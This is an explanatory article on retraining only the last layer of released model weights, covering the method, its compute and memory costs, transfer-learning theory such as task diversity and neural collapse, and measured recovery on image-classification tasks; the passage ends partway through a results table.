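# What retraining only the last layer can recover from released model weights

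## What does it mean to retrain only the last layer of a released model?

Last-layer retraining adapts a neural network to a new task by replacing only its output layer. A developer trains a network, usually at great expense, and publishes its weights, which are the learned numbers that determine what the network computes. Someone else downloads them, keeps every layer but the last unchanged, and fits a new last layer to labelled examples from a different task. For example, a network trained to name objects in photographs can become a classifier of flower species. The new layer is small, and a few dozen labelled examples per class can be enough to fit it. The statistical methods used to fit it are much older than deep learning.

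The method matters outside the laboratory because it needs nothing further from the developer once the weights are out. An *open-weight release* is the publication of a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, call such a model "downloadable" and stress the economics. A downstream user can add capabilities to it without paying for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of general data. The user also works out of reach of the filters that a developer can put on an online service. (Some developers sell a model's features through such a service and keep the weights. They can cut a customer off, which nobody can do to a downloaded file.)

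### Features and head

A network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. The layers before the last one together form a function f that turns an input x, such as an image or a text, into a list of d numbers, the *features*. The last layer, the *head*, turns the features into an answer. In most current models the head is linear, which means it is a table of numbers W with one row per possible answer, and the whole network computes W f(x), a list with one score per answer. Many heads also add a constant to each score, but appending a 1 to the features absorbs those constants into W. The layers in f are *frozen* when further training leaves their weights unchanged.

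The score for class k is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its matching weight in row k of W, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. If one feature tends to be large for images with petals and another for images with wheels, a head for flowers will have a large weight on the first, and a head for vehicles will have one on the second. Single features in real networks are rarely so easy to interpret, but the scores are calculated the same way.

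So a new head can only reweight the features. If f produces identical features for two birds of different species, no head can tell them apart, however many labelled birds the user collects. A linear head also draws only flat boundaries, so it can separate two classes only if some weighted sum of the features is higher for one than for the other.

The number of features is modest. *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (Kumar, Karhana and colleagues, 2026) lists 512 for ResNet-18, 2,048 for ResNet-50 and 768 for ViT-B/16, three widely used image networks. A language model computes one list of features for every token (a word or a piece of a word), so a user who wants one list for a whole text has to combine them. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) averages them. One of the models in that paper is Llama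 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta with about 8 billion weights and 4,096 features. Its original head uses about 525 million weights to score each of roughly 128,000 tokens as the possible next one, and a user who only wants to sort texts into ten topics needs none of those weights.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Download the weights, together with the code that runs them, and disregard the original head.
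2. Collect examples of the target task (the thing the new user wants done) with the right answer attached to each, and set some aside for testing.
3. Run every example through the frozen layers once and save the features. The frozen layers never change, so the features of a given example never change either, and one pass is enough no matter how long the fitting takes.
4. Fit W to the saved features and the labels, by least squares or by logistic regression.
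5. Compute the features of the examples set aside, apply the new head, and count how often it is right.

When the new head is linear, researchers call this *linear probing*, and they often do it to measure what a network's features contain, with no plan to use the classifier. Odonnat and colleagues ran it more than 144,000 times on 24 image and language models. In their image experiments, they rescaled each feature to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then fitted a logistic regression for at most 1,000 iterations, with a penalty on large weights. They saved features from eight places inside every layer. Even for a small network with 86 million weights, the features for a batch of 512 images took up about 144 MiB, so they streamed everything to disk. A user who needs only the features just below the head would store about 1.5 MiB for the same batch.

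Storing features becomes a burden when each input yields many lists of them. In *CanViT*, Berreby, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a new vision network to reproduce the features of a frozen one, DINOv3, across 13.2 million images. They computed the frozen features once and stored them, which took 19 TiB. They estimated that recomputing the features during training instead would have raised total training compute by about 41%.

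The test on unseen examples in step 5 is essential because a linear head with thousands of features can fit even random labels. With 4,096 features and a constant, a two-class head can perfectly separate up to 4,097 examples under any labelling, unless the examples happen to align in feature space, as when three lie on one line. Someone with 1,000 labelled texts should therefore expect a perfect score on those texts, whether or not the head can classify new ones.

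### Why the fitting has no bad local optima

Once the features are on disk, the deep network has dropped out of the problem, and what remains is ordinary regression. Put the features of the n examples side by side as the columns of a table F. Put the right answers in a table Y, with a 1 in the row of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Least squares looks for the W that minimises

‖W F − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

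where λ, a positive number that the user picks, penalises large weights. The expression is quadratic in W, and setting its derivative to zero gives the answer outright:

W = Y Fᵀ (F Fᵀ + λI)⁻¹

For 4,096 features, that means solving a system of 4,096 linear equations for each class, and the coefficients are the same for every class. An ordinary computer can do this.

Logistic regression has no such formula, but its problem has the same shape. Write w_k for row k of W. For an example with features f and correct class y, the loss is

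log Σₖ exp(w_k · f) − w_y · f

The first term is a convex function of the scores, the scores are linear in W, and the second term is linear in W too, so the sum is convex. Convex means bowl-shaped: a straight line between two points on the surface never passes below the surface. In a bowl, a place where no small step leads downhill is the bottom. With the penalty added there is exactly one bottom, so two people with the same features, labels and penalty end up with the same head wherever they start. (The penalty does real work. If some head separates the examples perfectly, the bare logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum.)

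The loss surface may no longer be a bowl once two layers are trained together. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, trained to return the input unchanged. Its loss, (ab − 1)², is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is 1 halfway between them, at a = b = 0. The slope at that halfway point is also zero, so a training run that began exactly there would never move. Training a whole network seldom gets stuck so badly, but the result does depend on the starting point and the step size. When Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned an image network for comparison, they tried four learning rates with three random seeds each, whereas each of their logistic regressions needed only one fit.

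The guarantee covers the fit to the training examples and stops there. The best possible head on uninformative features is still a bad classifier.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

*Full fine-tuning* continues training from the released weights and can change all of them. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), introduced in *LoRA* by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product BA of two much thinner trainable matrices, so the layer computes (W₀ + BA)x instead of W₀x. Both methods alter the model's features, which training a new head cannot do.

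LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but still many more than training a new head does. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports about 3 million trainable parameters for LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B at rank 1, the smallest possible rank. A ten-class head on the same model has 40,970.

### What it costs

That last figure is 4,096 weights for each of ten classes, plus ten constants. That is about five for every million weights in the model.

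Computing the features takes most of the computation. A standard rule is that a forward pass takes about 2 operations per weight per token and a training step takes about 6. The rule appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and an appendix to *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model for code, has a short derivation. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations because it computes how the loss changes with both the weights and the inputs of each layer.

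Running 10,000 labelled texts of 512 tokens each, or 5.12 million tokens, once through a model with 8 billion weights takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, at 2 operations per weight per token. This estimate leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text, which adds less than 1% at 512 tokens. The developer pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations, at 6 per weight per token. That is nearly nine million times as many operations as the user needs to run the labelled texts.

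On a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for one data-centre chip, computing the features takes about three and a half minutes. Pretraining on that single chip would take 57 years. Fitting the head with 1,000 iterations over the stored features takes roughly 1.6 × 10¹² operations, about one fifty-thousandth of the number needed to compute the features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, likewise report that retraining the last layer of large image networks takes minutes on a single GPU.

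| What the user or developer does | Numbers trained | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Fits a new ten-class head | 40,970 | 8 × 10¹⁶, once |
| Trains a rank-1 LoRA | about 3 million | about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ per pass over the texts |
| Fine-tunes the full model | about 8 billion | about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ per pass over the texts |
| Pretrains the model | about 8 billion | 7 × 10²³ |

The LoRA row is based on a compute saving of about a third. Training still has to propagate gradients back through every layer, but it can skip computing gradients for the frozen weights, which leaves roughly 4 of the 6 operations. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, also puts the remaining compute at about 67%.

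One pass of full fine-tuning takes only three times as many operations as extracting the features, and on a data set this small, both are manageable with a rented processor. The difference in memory is larger. Full fine-tuning has to store a gradient and some running averages for each of the 8 billion weights, often at higher precision than the weights themselves. According to Thinking Machines Lab, it usually requires at least ten times as many accelerators as running the model. Fitting a new head requires only enough hardware to run the model.

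### The recovery fraction

Raw accuracy is a poor way to compare a new head with full fine-tuning across tasks. A head that scores 80% has done badly if full fine-tuning reaches 99%, and very well if full fine-tuning reaches 81%. The *recovery fraction* puts such cases on one scale. It is the share of the gain from full fine-tuning, over a stated baseline, that a new head achieves alone:

recovery fraction = (new head − baseline) / (full fine-tuning − baseline)

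If the baseline scored 50%, the new head 80% and full fine-tuning 90%, the new head would recover 30 of the 40 points that full fine-tuning gains over the baseline, or 75%.

The fraction depends on the baseline, even when the 80% and the 90% stay the same. If the task has ten equally common classes and the baseline is guessing, at 10%, the fraction rises to 70/80, or 87.5%. If the baseline is a 70% classifier that the user could have built without the released model, it falls to 10/20, or 50%. Guessing is too easy a baseline for measuring what a release has made possible, because the released weights then get credit for all the accuracy that some other classifier could have reached with the same labelled examples. A better baseline is the best model that the user could have trained from those examples without the download, or a head on the features of an untrained network of the same design.

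Odonnat and colleagues report their results in a similar form, and their data make a good illustration. They fitted heads at many points inside each network and asked how much of the gain from the best point a fixed rule of thumb would capture, with a head on the final layer's output as the baseline. For Llama 3.1 8B the baseline averaged 59.9% across 24 text-classification tasks, the rule of thumb 62.3% and the best point 62.8%, which makes the captured share 83%. Measured from zero, the same accuracies would give 99%. (Their ceiling is the best place to attach a head and full fine-tuning plays no part in it, so the 83% is not a recovery fraction in the sense above.)

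The fraction also becomes very noisy when full fine-tuning barely beats the baseline. If the baseline is 50% and full fine-tuning reaches 52%, a one-point change in the new head's accuracy moves the fraction by 50 percentage points. Full fine-tuning is a ceiling only if it is tuned properly. Poor tuning makes the new head look better than it should, and on some tasks the head outperforms full fine-tuning, which puts the fraction above 100%.

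### From off-the-shelf image features to foundation models

The practice became common in computer vision soon after large networks began winning image-recognition contests. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) wanted to use such a network for tasks that had too few labelled images to train one. They trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by object, and froze it. They then fitted logistic regressions and support vector machines (another linear classifier with a convex fitting problem) on its features, using 30 images per class in one experiment. They also released the weights so that others could extract features without repeating the training.

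A year later Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, did the same with a network that other people had built. OverFeat was public, and its makers had trained it on 1.2 million images to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. Razavian's group took 4,096 features from it and trained a linear support vector machine on them for tasks increasingly unlike the original one: recognising objects in other photographs, then indoor scenes, bird and flower species, and attributes of people. The last task was retrieving matching images, for which they compared features directly and fitted no classifier. They had expected the features to perform poorly at some point as the tasks became less similar to the original. On most of the tasks, this simple method beat systems that specialists had built by hand, and the group advised that any new recognition method "must be compared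 against" this baseline.

Neither group limited itself strictly to replacing the last layer. Razavian and colleagues used features from the first of OverFeat's fully connected layers, and Donahue and colleagues got their best result on one object-recognition benchmark from the layer below the final hidden one. Some researchers still attach the head to a slightly earlier layer, and Odonnat and colleagues find that this often improves results in current models. Whichever layer they choose, users keep the weights frozen, store the features and fit one linear model.

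Linear probing later became a standard test of a network's quality. Odonnat and colleagues trace it to a 2017 paper in which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used linear classifiers to diagnose what each layer of a network had learned. Developers now use it to evaluate *foundation models*, large networks pretrained on broad data, often without labels, for many later uses. The frozen part has since grown much larger. The largest DINOv3 model has 7 billion weights and was trained on 1.7 billion images. But it computes 4,096 features per image patch, as many as Razavian and colleagues took from OverFeat for a whole image, so a ten-class head on it would be no bigger than one from 2014.

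Retraining only the last layer is appealing in medicine, where expert labels on scans are scarce and expensive, but medical images are also a hard case for the method. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) review attempts to adapt these models. They warn that models pretrained on everyday photographs often do poorly when applied directly to medical images, which tend to be grey, noisy, low in contrast and often three-dimensional. Many of the remedies they survey retrain layers well before the last one.

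## When does theory say a new last layer will be enough?

Whether a new last layer succeeds depends on what information the frozen layers keep and in what form. A network with three inputs is small enough to work through by hand.

### A toy model with three inputs

Suppose that every input consists of three independent numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each with mean zero and variance one. A developer releases a network whose features are just x₁ and x₂, perhaps because the source task never depended on x₃. A user then fits a linear head by least squares, with unlimited labelled examples, so there is no sampling error. The measure of success is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain.

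| Target task | Best linear head | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 2x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| x₁ + x₃ | x₁ | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ × x₂ | 0 | 0 |

The first target is a weighted sum of the features, so the head recovers it exactly. The sum x₁ + x₃ has variance 2, but the head can recover only x₁, which leaves an error of variance 1. The features don't help predict x₃ alone, so the best prediction is its mean, zero.

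The features x₁ and x₂ determine their product, but the best linear head for predicting it is again zero. With independent features of unit variance, least squares gives each feature a weight equal to its covariance with the target. For x₁ that is E[x₁ · x₁x₂] = E[x₁²] E[x₂] = 1 × 0 = 0, and the same holds for x₂. If full fine-tuning can solve all four tasks and the baseline always predicts the mean, the R² values in the table are also recovery fractions.

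The last two targets have the same score but need different remedies. The features contain no information about x₃, so no head can recover it. They do determine the product x₁x₂, but a linear head can't compute it from them. A user could recover the product completely by adding it as a third feature or by using a small nonlinear network as the head. Collecting more labels for a linear head helps in neither case.

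In real networks it is harder to tell which of the two is happening, but comparing linear and nonlinear heads gives a clue. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, fitted a linear head and a two-layer nonlinear head to the same frozen image features. In recognising aircraft models, a ResNet-50 scored 44.8% with the linear head, 45.5% with the nonlinear one and 83.5% after full fine-tuning. Across eight combinations of network and data set, the nonlinear head's accuracy ranged from 0.1 points below the linear head's to 1.25 points above it. So a small nonlinear head trained on the available examples could close very little of the gap on aircraft, though a larger head with more examples might have closed more. When Li's group retrained one middle block of the network along with the head, accuracy rose to 72.0%. Everything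 before that block stayed frozen, so the early layers must still have carried much of the missing information, which the later layers had either discarded or left hard to extract.

The toy model assumes independent inputs, but real inputs are rarely independent, so it can understate what a new head recovers. If x₃ has a correlation of 0.6 with x₁, a head for x₃ puts a weight of 0.6 on x₁ and reaches an R² of 0.36. On new data where x₁ and x₃ are uncorrelated, however, the same head has a mean squared error of 1.36, which is worse than the 1 from always predicting zero.

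### How many examples the head needs

With a limited number of labels, good features help because they leave the user fewer numbers to estimate. Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, calculate the saving. In their basic setting the developer has T source tasks with n₁ examples each. An input is a list of d numbers, the features are k weighted sums of them, with k much smaller than d, and each task has its own linear head. The developer fits the features and all T heads together. The user freezes the features and fits one new head to n₂ examples of the target task. The excess error, meaning the squared error beyond that of the best possible predictor, is then at most of order

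σ² × ( dk / (n₁T) + k / n₂ )

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. Both fractions divide the quantity of numbers to estimate by the quantity of examples. The features are a d-by-k table, which the developer estimates from all n₁T source examples pooled together. The head has k weights, which the user estimates from n₂ examples. A user without the shared features has to estimate d weights from the same n₂ examples, for an error of order σ² × d/n₂.

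If d = 10,000, k = 50, n₁T = 10⁸ and n₂ = 1,000, the source term is 500,000/10⁸ = 0.005 and the target term is 50/1,000 = 0.05. The total is then 0.055σ². Training from scratch gives 10σ², which is useless, because 1,000 examples cannot determine 10,000 weights. Matching 0.055σ² from scratch would take about 182,000 labelled examples. The user's own data is the bottleneck here, since unlimited source data would lower the total only to 0.05σ², while doubling the user's labels would lower it to 0.03σ².

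These figures leave out an unknown constant and a factor of log(κn₁) in the source term, where κ measures how unevenly the inputs spread in different directions. For perfectly even inputs and a million examples per source task, the logarithmic factor is about 14, which raises the total to 0.12σ². That is still about 80 times lower than 10σ². The theorem also requires at least 2k source tasks and an n₁ well above d. A hundred tasks with a million examples each would qualify, but 10,000 tasks with 10,000 examples each would not. The bound is an average over randomly drawn target tasks, whereas a user normally has one fixed target. For that case, Du's group prove a bound that is up to k times weaker, or about 0.30σ² before the logarithm for a hundred tasks with a million examples each.

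The formula bounds the error of a retrained head under Du and colleagues' assumption that the same k features suffice for every task, including the target. It therefore can't be used to predict whether a given target will transfer. Of the four targets in the toy model, only 2x₁ − x₂ meets that assumption. Du and colleagues also assume that the source inputs vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary, and the bound grows without limit as that coverage shrinks to zero. Linearity matters less, because they prove similar results for nonlinear features, with a measure of the features' complexity in place of dk, and for a two-layer network in which the user retrains only the output layer.

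More recent theory drops the source labels. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, model pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which unlabelled inputs vary most. The developer keeps the top m directions as features, and the user fits a least-squares head on them. For large data sets with Gaussian inputs, they derive exact formulas for the error instead of upper bounds, and split it into three parts:

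- *Missing signal* is the part of the target that the head cannot estimate from the features and labels it has. Principal component analysis selects by variance alone, so if x₃ happens to vary less than x₁ and x₂, a developer who keeps two features loses x₃, however much a later user needs it.
- *Leaked signal* corresponds to the correlation effect above, where part of a discarded direction reappears in the weights on the features that remain.
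- *Variance* comes from noise in the labels. The discarded part of the target adds to it, because from the head's features it looks like more noise.

With m features and a larger number n of labels, the variance part is the noise multiplied by m/(n − m). For 50 features and 1,000 labels this factor is 0.053, close to the 0.05 from Du's formula. The factor grows very large as m approaches n. Under these assumptions, a head on the 4,096 features of Llama 3.1 8B, fitted to 4,000 labels with no penalty on large weights, would multiply the noise by about 42. With 41,000 labels the factor would be 0.11.

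Discarding features can therefore improve a head. In the model of Njaradi and colleagues, heavy compression works best when pretraining data are abundant and labels are scarce. Keeping every feature works best when labels are plentiful, or when pretraining data are too scarce to identify the right directions. They tested this on sentiment classification with Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints. With 2,000 labels, checkpoints with more pretraining did best with fewer features, and with many more labels, compression helped little or not at all. But with only about 100 labels, the best number of features was high again. They connect this to a weak match between the task and the directions of greatest variance, so a user with very few labels cannot count on compression to help.

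Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) prove in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* that a better pretrained model reduces the number of target examples a user needs. Their framework covers adapters, low-rank adaptation and partial fine-tuning, all of which can change the features, so the proof does not directly extend to training only a new head.

### Why the source tasks have to be diverse

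A developer can infer the right features only from the answers to the source tasks. Suppose the right shared features are x₁ and x₂, but every source task is some multiple of x₁. A network with the features x₁ and x₃ then also fits the source data perfectly, so the developer can't tell from those data which pair is right. The released model may therefore lack x₂ when a user's target is x₂, even if the developer had unlimited source data and made no mistake.

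Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, turn this into a general condition, which they call task diversity. Take any candidate features h, and compare them with the right ones, using the best available head in each case. Let A(h) be the extra error from using h, averaged over the source tasks, and let B(h) be the extra error on the worst new task that a user might choose. The source tasks are diverse, with parameters ν and ε, if every candidate h satisfies

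B(h) ≤ A(h)/ν + ε

When ν is large and ε is small, features that do well on the source tasks must also do well on every new task in the set. Features can have a large target error despite a negligible source error if ν is tiny. In the example, the features x₁ and x₃ have A = 0 but fail completely on x₂, so no positive ν satisfies the condition unless ε is at least as large as the error on x₂.

For linear heads, ν depends on how strongly the source tasks use their least-used direction. The measure of this is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix aaᵀ averaged over all the source tasks, where a is a task's correct head written as a vector. If half the tasks are x₁ and half are x₂, it is 0.5. If half are x₁ + 0.1x₂ and half are x₁ − 0.1x₂, it is 0.01. Both sets of tasks involve both features, but the second provides much less information about x₂. In Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound for logistic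 regression, the source part of the error is divided by this eigenvalue and shrinks only with the square root of the amount of source data. Making up for the drop from 0.5 to 0.01 would therefore take 2,500 times as many examples per source task.

A model built for one narrow purpose is in a worse position. A spam filter that outputs a single score has one head vector, so its training identifies one direction in feature space. Whenever there are fewer source tasks than features, some direction goes unused and the eigenvalue is zero. Tripuraneni's group expect training on very similar tasks to teach only "a narrow slice of the representation". The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a new last layer can sort the same emails by topic. The new layer might still work, because task diversity is sufficient but not necessary. A network starts with random features, which preserve much of their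 input, and training on spam doesn't necessarily erase all of that information.

A single source task can be diverse if it has many classes. Du and colleagues show that their bound carries over to one multi-class problem, provided the classes together use all the features. This better describes a network trained on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, and arguably a language model that chooses among 128,000 tokens. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Few-Shot Adaptation of Foundation Models via Multitask Finetuning*, extend the diversity condition to models pretrained without human labels, treating a hidden word as the class to predict. They add a second quantity, *consistency*, which measures the most a target task can lose by using the features that are best for a set of auxiliary tasks instead of those that are best for the target. In their bound, better pretraining reduces the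 part of the error that is divided by ν but does not change the consistency term. If the auxiliary tasks need x₁ and x₂ and the target is x₃, that term accounts for the entire loss.

Experiments that deliberately vary diversity are still small. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) describes networks trained on varying numbers of tasks involving integers and permutations. For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, linear heads for mathematical properties outside the training tasks generally became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. This trend agrees with the theory, though each setting had only three runs and the scale was tiny compared with any released model.

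### Neural collapse

The length of training matters as well as the diversity of the source tasks, because the features of a classifier trained for long enough tend to lose all information except the class. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 as *neural collapse*. Late in training, the features of all examples in a class converge towards the class mean, while the means of different classes spread out until they are equally far apart.

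Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that this helps a user with few examples. They measure collapse for a pair of classes as

V = (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 × squared distance between the means)

Tight, well-separated clusters have a small V, and a handful of examples is enough to locate each one. If each class has variance 1 and the means are 10 apart, V is 0.01. For k classes with n examples each, a classifier that picks the nearest class mean has an expected error of at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n). With two classes and five examples of each, that comes to 19%. (With five classes it is 77%, barely better than the 80% error of guessing, so the bound is loose.)

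But the network was never trained to collapse the user's new classes. Galanti's group prove that collapse carries over to new classes if there are enough source classes and the source and target classes are drawn at random from the same pool. They then trained networks on 5 to 60 classes and fitted heads to five images from each new class. With more source classes, the new classes collapsed more tightly and the heads became more accurate.

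Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion with a thought experiment. A network is trained to tell animals from objects, using ten equally common kinds of image, five of animals and five of objects. If its features collapse completely, it maps every image to one of two points. A new last layer trained to identify all ten kinds can give only one answer per point, so its accuracy cannot exceed 20%, however much data is used to train it.

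Their experiments support this, with two qualifications. They pretrained networks on two broad classes, saved checkpoints along the way and adapted each one to the finer classes. Checkpoints with more collapse on the source data had lower accuracy after adaptation. But the group fine-tuned the whole network, after finding that training only a new head did much worse. They also never observed full collapse on test images, so the 20% ceiling is a limiting case.

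Distinguishing collapse on source data from collapse on target data resolves much of the conflict. Li's group measured both and found that more collapse on source data went with worse transfer. More collapse on target data, however, went with a more accurate linear head, across several network designs, across the layers of one network, and for CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. In the toy model's terms, collapse on the source classes is how x₃ gets lost, while collapse on the target classes is a sign that the features the user needs have survived in a form a linear head can use.

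Both halves of this explanation have weaknesses. The finding on target data is almost true by definition, since classes that form tight, separate clusters are easy to classify. The finding on source data fails at the extreme, because an untrained network shows no collapse at all and its features are poor. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, the benefit of less source collapse ended at a score of about 1, and in another it continued past 2, so a developer could not pick a safe value in advance.

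Source collapse is a reasonable guide to which layer of a given network to use, but a poor one for choosing between networks. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), the most collapsed layer of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes had an average error of 84% on eight other data sets, against 57% for a less collapsed layer. On the source classes, the most collapsed layer did better, with 13.6% error against 16.4%. Yet the corresponding layer of a second network was more collapsed than that 57% layer and had a transfer error of only 42%.

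The relation between the tasks matters, as does where the measurement is taken. Galanti's new classes are drawn from the same pool as the source classes, while Hui's are subdivisions of the source classes, and collapse destroys the within-class differences needed to tell subdivisions apart. The two results don't contradict each other, because Galanti's guarantee weakens as the number of source classes falls and guarantees nothing when there are only two.

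A 2026 refinement explains how one set of frozen features can serve many tasks without collapsing to a few points. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, count only the variance along the line between two class means. If the means are a distance D apart and the variance along that line is s², an example ends up on the wrong side only if it strays by more than D/2. With the means known exactly, the probability of that is at most

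4r / (1 + 4r), where r = s²/D²

With s² = 1 and D = 10, the error is at most 3.8%, however widely the features vary in other directions. If all 768 features of a ViT-B/16 had variance 1, the older V would be 7.68 and its bound would guarantee nothing. When examples are few, high total variance still adds error because it makes the class means harder to estimate, but this error fades as the user labels more examples.

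Luthra's group found this pattern in image networks trained without labels. Over 1,000 epochs, the variance ratio along class-separating lines fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.12, while the total variance ratio fell only modestly. They also prove that if two labellings of the same data are balanced and statistically independent, and each has small variance along its own class-separating line, the two lines must be nearly perpendicular. On synthetic images that varied independently in colour, background, shape and size, the lines for different properties did become nearly perpendicular during training, so a head could classify one property with little interference from the others. The tests on photographs were less demanding because they used pairs of classes from a subset of ImageNet, and several of the networks had already trained on ImageNet images without the labels. These results therefore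 give little indication of how well the features would work on tasks far from the pretraining data.

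## How much performance does a new last layer recover on a different task?

A linear head on a good frozen network can come close to full fine-tuning on everyday photographs. It recovers much less performance on unfamiliar kinds of images, or on questions that depend on information the network didn't need for its source task, and it sometimes does worse than a network trained from scratch. Most of the evidence comes from image classification, where researchers have run the same procedure on dozens of tasks.

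### From flowers to cell microscopy

The vision half of the study by Odonnat and colleagues covers 15 public image networks, the smallest with 22 million weights and the largest with 7 billion. They froze each one and fitted linear heads for 18 classification tasks. The networks belong to four families. The oldest, a group of ViT models, learned to sort 14 million labelled photographs into about 21,000 classes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and AIMv2 learned to generate image patches and text. Every family has a member with 307 million weights, so two of them can be compared at the same size on nine of the tasks:

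| Target task | Classes | Training images | Older supervised ViT | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower species | 102 | 1,020 | 89.9% | 99.7% |
| Land use in satellite images | 10 | 21,600 | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| Objects in clip art | 345 | 39,066 | 59.9% | 85.1% |
| Aircraft models | 100 | 6,667 | 49.6% | 78.9% |
| Objects in sketches | 345 | 56,308 | 45.1% | 77.4% |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 182 | 129,809 | 62.8% | 67.1% |
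| Objects in quick drawings | 345 | 138,000 | 43.5% | 61.0% |
| Objects in infographics | 345 | 42,560 | 23.9% | 49.9% |
| Genetic treatments in cell-microscopy images (RxRx1) | 1,139 | 40,612 | 2.1% | 5.1% |

Neither a shortage of labels nor the number of classes explains the fall. The flower head had ten training images per species and made almost no mistakes, while the quick-drawing head had 400 per class and got 39% of the test drawings wrong. Four of the tasks in the table use the same list of 345 objects, yet DINOv3's accuracy drops from 85.1% on clip art to 77.4% on sketches, 61.0% on quick drawings and 49.9% on infographics.

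Full fine-tuning would probably not eliminate this fall, because many quick drawings are scribbles that a person would struggle to name, and an infographic may show its object as a tiny icon in a page of text. Odonnat and colleagues did not fine-tune any network on these tasks, so their scores show how accurate a new last layer is, but not how much more accurate full fine-tuning would be.

The same caution applies to the 5.1% accuracy on cell images. This is about 58 times the accuracy of guessing among 1,139 treatments, so the features carry some relevant information, but 5.1% is still too low to be useful for most purposes. The test images also come from different laboratory batches than the training images, so the test involves a distribution shift as well as an unfamiliar subject.

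The 99.7% on flowers, at the other end of the table, may overstate how well the features work on new images. Odonnat and colleagues point out that developers typically pretrain on flower and pet data sets like these. The network may therefore have already been trained on these pictures, though not on their labels.

DINOv3 beats the older ViT by about 14 points on average across all 18 tasks (79.8% against 66.0%), but by 32 points on sketches. The gap is only 3 points on cell images, where both models nearly fail, and 1 point on satellite images, where both do well. Better pretraining has made the most difference on tasks of medium difficulty.

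Larger models are not always more accurate. The 632-million-weight ViT averages 60.4%, less than the ViT half its size. On quick drawings, the 22-million-weight DINOv3 scores 62.7%, slightly more than the 307-million-weight one, and only the 7-billion-weight model does clearly better, at 68.2%. But on infographics, accuracy rises with each increase in size, from 36.4% to 61.5%.

### How close the head comes to full fine-tuning

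Odonnat and colleagues did run full fine-tuning on four other tasks or variants, using the ViT with 86 million weights. These were flower recognition, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and two versions of CIFAR-10, one with reduced contrast and one with added speckle noise. The head and the fine-tuned network started from the same weights and learned from the same data sets, so a recovery fraction makes sense here, with guessing as the baseline.

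| Target task | New head | Full fine-tuning | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower species | 98.3% | 99.2% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 99.0% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, low contrast | 82.2% | 97.2% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 60.1% | 89.6% | 63% |

The three versions of CIFAR-10 have the same classes, and recovery falls as the pictures look less like ordinary photographs. (The corrupted versions also have fewer training images, 8,000 instead of 50,000, which may account for some of the fall.)

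The head can recover a high fraction of the gain and still make many more errors than the fine-tuned network. On clean CIFAR-10, it recovers 91% of the gain but misclassifies 8.6% of the images, nearly nine times the fine-tuned network's 1.0%.

Two details of the set-up probably lower the heads' performance. Each head takes as input the average of the features over all patches of the image, whereas this ViT's original head used a separate summary token. Fine-tuning also used randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the training images, but the heads were trained on only one version of each image.

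Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) used a stricter baseline than guessing in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*. They assembled 19 tasks, known as VTAB, and gave each method 1,000 labelled images per task. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, fine-tuned one pretrained on ImageNet labels, and fitted linear heads to the same pretrained network with its weights frozen. All three methods had the same small search over training settings.

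Averaging their published scores within each group of tasks gives these recovery fractions, with training from scratch as the baseline:

| Tasks | From scratch | New head | Full fine-tuning | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (7) | 26.9% | 66.2% | 72.6% | 86% |
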